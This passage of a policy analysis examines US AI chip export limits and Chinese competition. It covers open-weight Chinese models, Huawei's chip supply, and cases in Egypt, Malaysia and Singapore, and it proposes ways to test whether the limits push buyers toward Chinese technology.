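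A company that gives away a model gets much less control. It can't take back a copy, and it earns nothing from a Brazilian bank that runs one on Nvidia chips. The bank can also switch to another model fairly easily, although it would have to repeat its tests and any additional training. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, foreign users would keep their current models but miss later versions.

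Free models give China a subtler kind of influence. Many people might get answers on subjects such as Taiwan that are shaped by Chinese censorship, unless local developers retrain the models. Developers who are used to one company's models may also buy its paid services later. American companies can't charge or cut off customers who use free Chinese models, so the US loses some leverage even if China gains little.

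Models could eventually help Huawei sell chips as well. DeepSeek has published software that lets developers use the same programming interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, which reduces the work of switching. That weakens the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA software, which is central to the case for selling American chips widely. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to switch as long as Nvidia's chips are better and available.

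### Was Chinese competition contained at home?

In February 2025 Rhodium Group wrote that American policy assumed the United States could largely confine Chinese AI competition to China. Under this assumption, demand from Chinese chip designers would exceed what SMIC could make, leaving nothing for export. Washington could then attach conditions to American chips without worrying that a Chinese rival would offer chips with fewer conditions. Rhodium doubted the assumption because SMIC might keep improving and the state might shift SMIC's capacity from phone chips to AI chips.

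For chips, the assumption has held so far, though memory has been at least as much of an obstacle as SMIC. The signs of a shortage that Rhodium suggested watching for have largely appeared. Huawei's supply falls far short of demand in China, and prices have jumped. There has been no wave of foreign data centers equipped with Chinese chips, which Rhodium expected to see if the assumption failed.

Rhodium pointed out that the assumption was already failing for AI models. Limits on chip exports could not have prevented that, since Chinese developers had already trained the models and published the weights.

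A government can use a Chinese offer to seek better terms from Washington even if China can't supply a whole industry. The offer only has to be believable for one project. Egypt got the State Department to organize a counteroffer after Huawei made a bid that included about 2,000 chips. This helps small buyers more than large ones, because an offer from Huawei to supply Malaysia with a million chips would not be believable.

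### Limits, price or politics

If a country does choose Chinese technology, opponents of the limits will probably blame the limits. But buyers may have other reasons, and the cases so far give little support to that explanation:

| Case | American limit at the time | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt considers Huawei chips, August 2026 | License required, with approval presumed under the 2023 policy | Military and surveillance use; relations with Beijing |
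| Malaysia considers Huawei chips, September 2026 | None for ordinary buyers | Price; control over national data |
| Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, November 2025 | None for ordinary buyers | Quality and price of the model |

*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions, who said the government regards its decision as purely commercial. Governments like to describe sensitive choices that way, but Malaysia could have bought Nvidia chips freely at the time. At the price CSIS used, its whole budget would have paid for about 20,000 H100s, less than half of what even the January 2025 rule would have let the country import under ordinary licenses. Fear of future limits may have influenced the decision, since Washington had been considering them for more than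 a year. That would be an argument against unpredictable American policy, but not necessarily against a stable cap.

Better evidence would be a buyer that ordered American chips, had a license refused or delayed, and then bought Chinese ones for the same project. The competing bids would also have to show that the Chinese offer wasn't cheaper after counting electricity, financing and any subsidy. The evidence would be stronger still if the buyer went back to Nvidia once it could get a license.

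Brazil is on the November 2026 rule's list of five countries and Mexico is not, so researchers could compare how many Chinese chips companies install in each. They could also compare companies within Malaysia, where local operators need licenses and American ones don't. If the local operators start buying from Huawei while similar companies in unrestricted countries keep buying from Nvidia, the limits are probably the cause. If both groups turn to Huawei, price or politics is more likely the cause. If Huawei has no chips to sell, the local operators may go without, whatever they would prefer.
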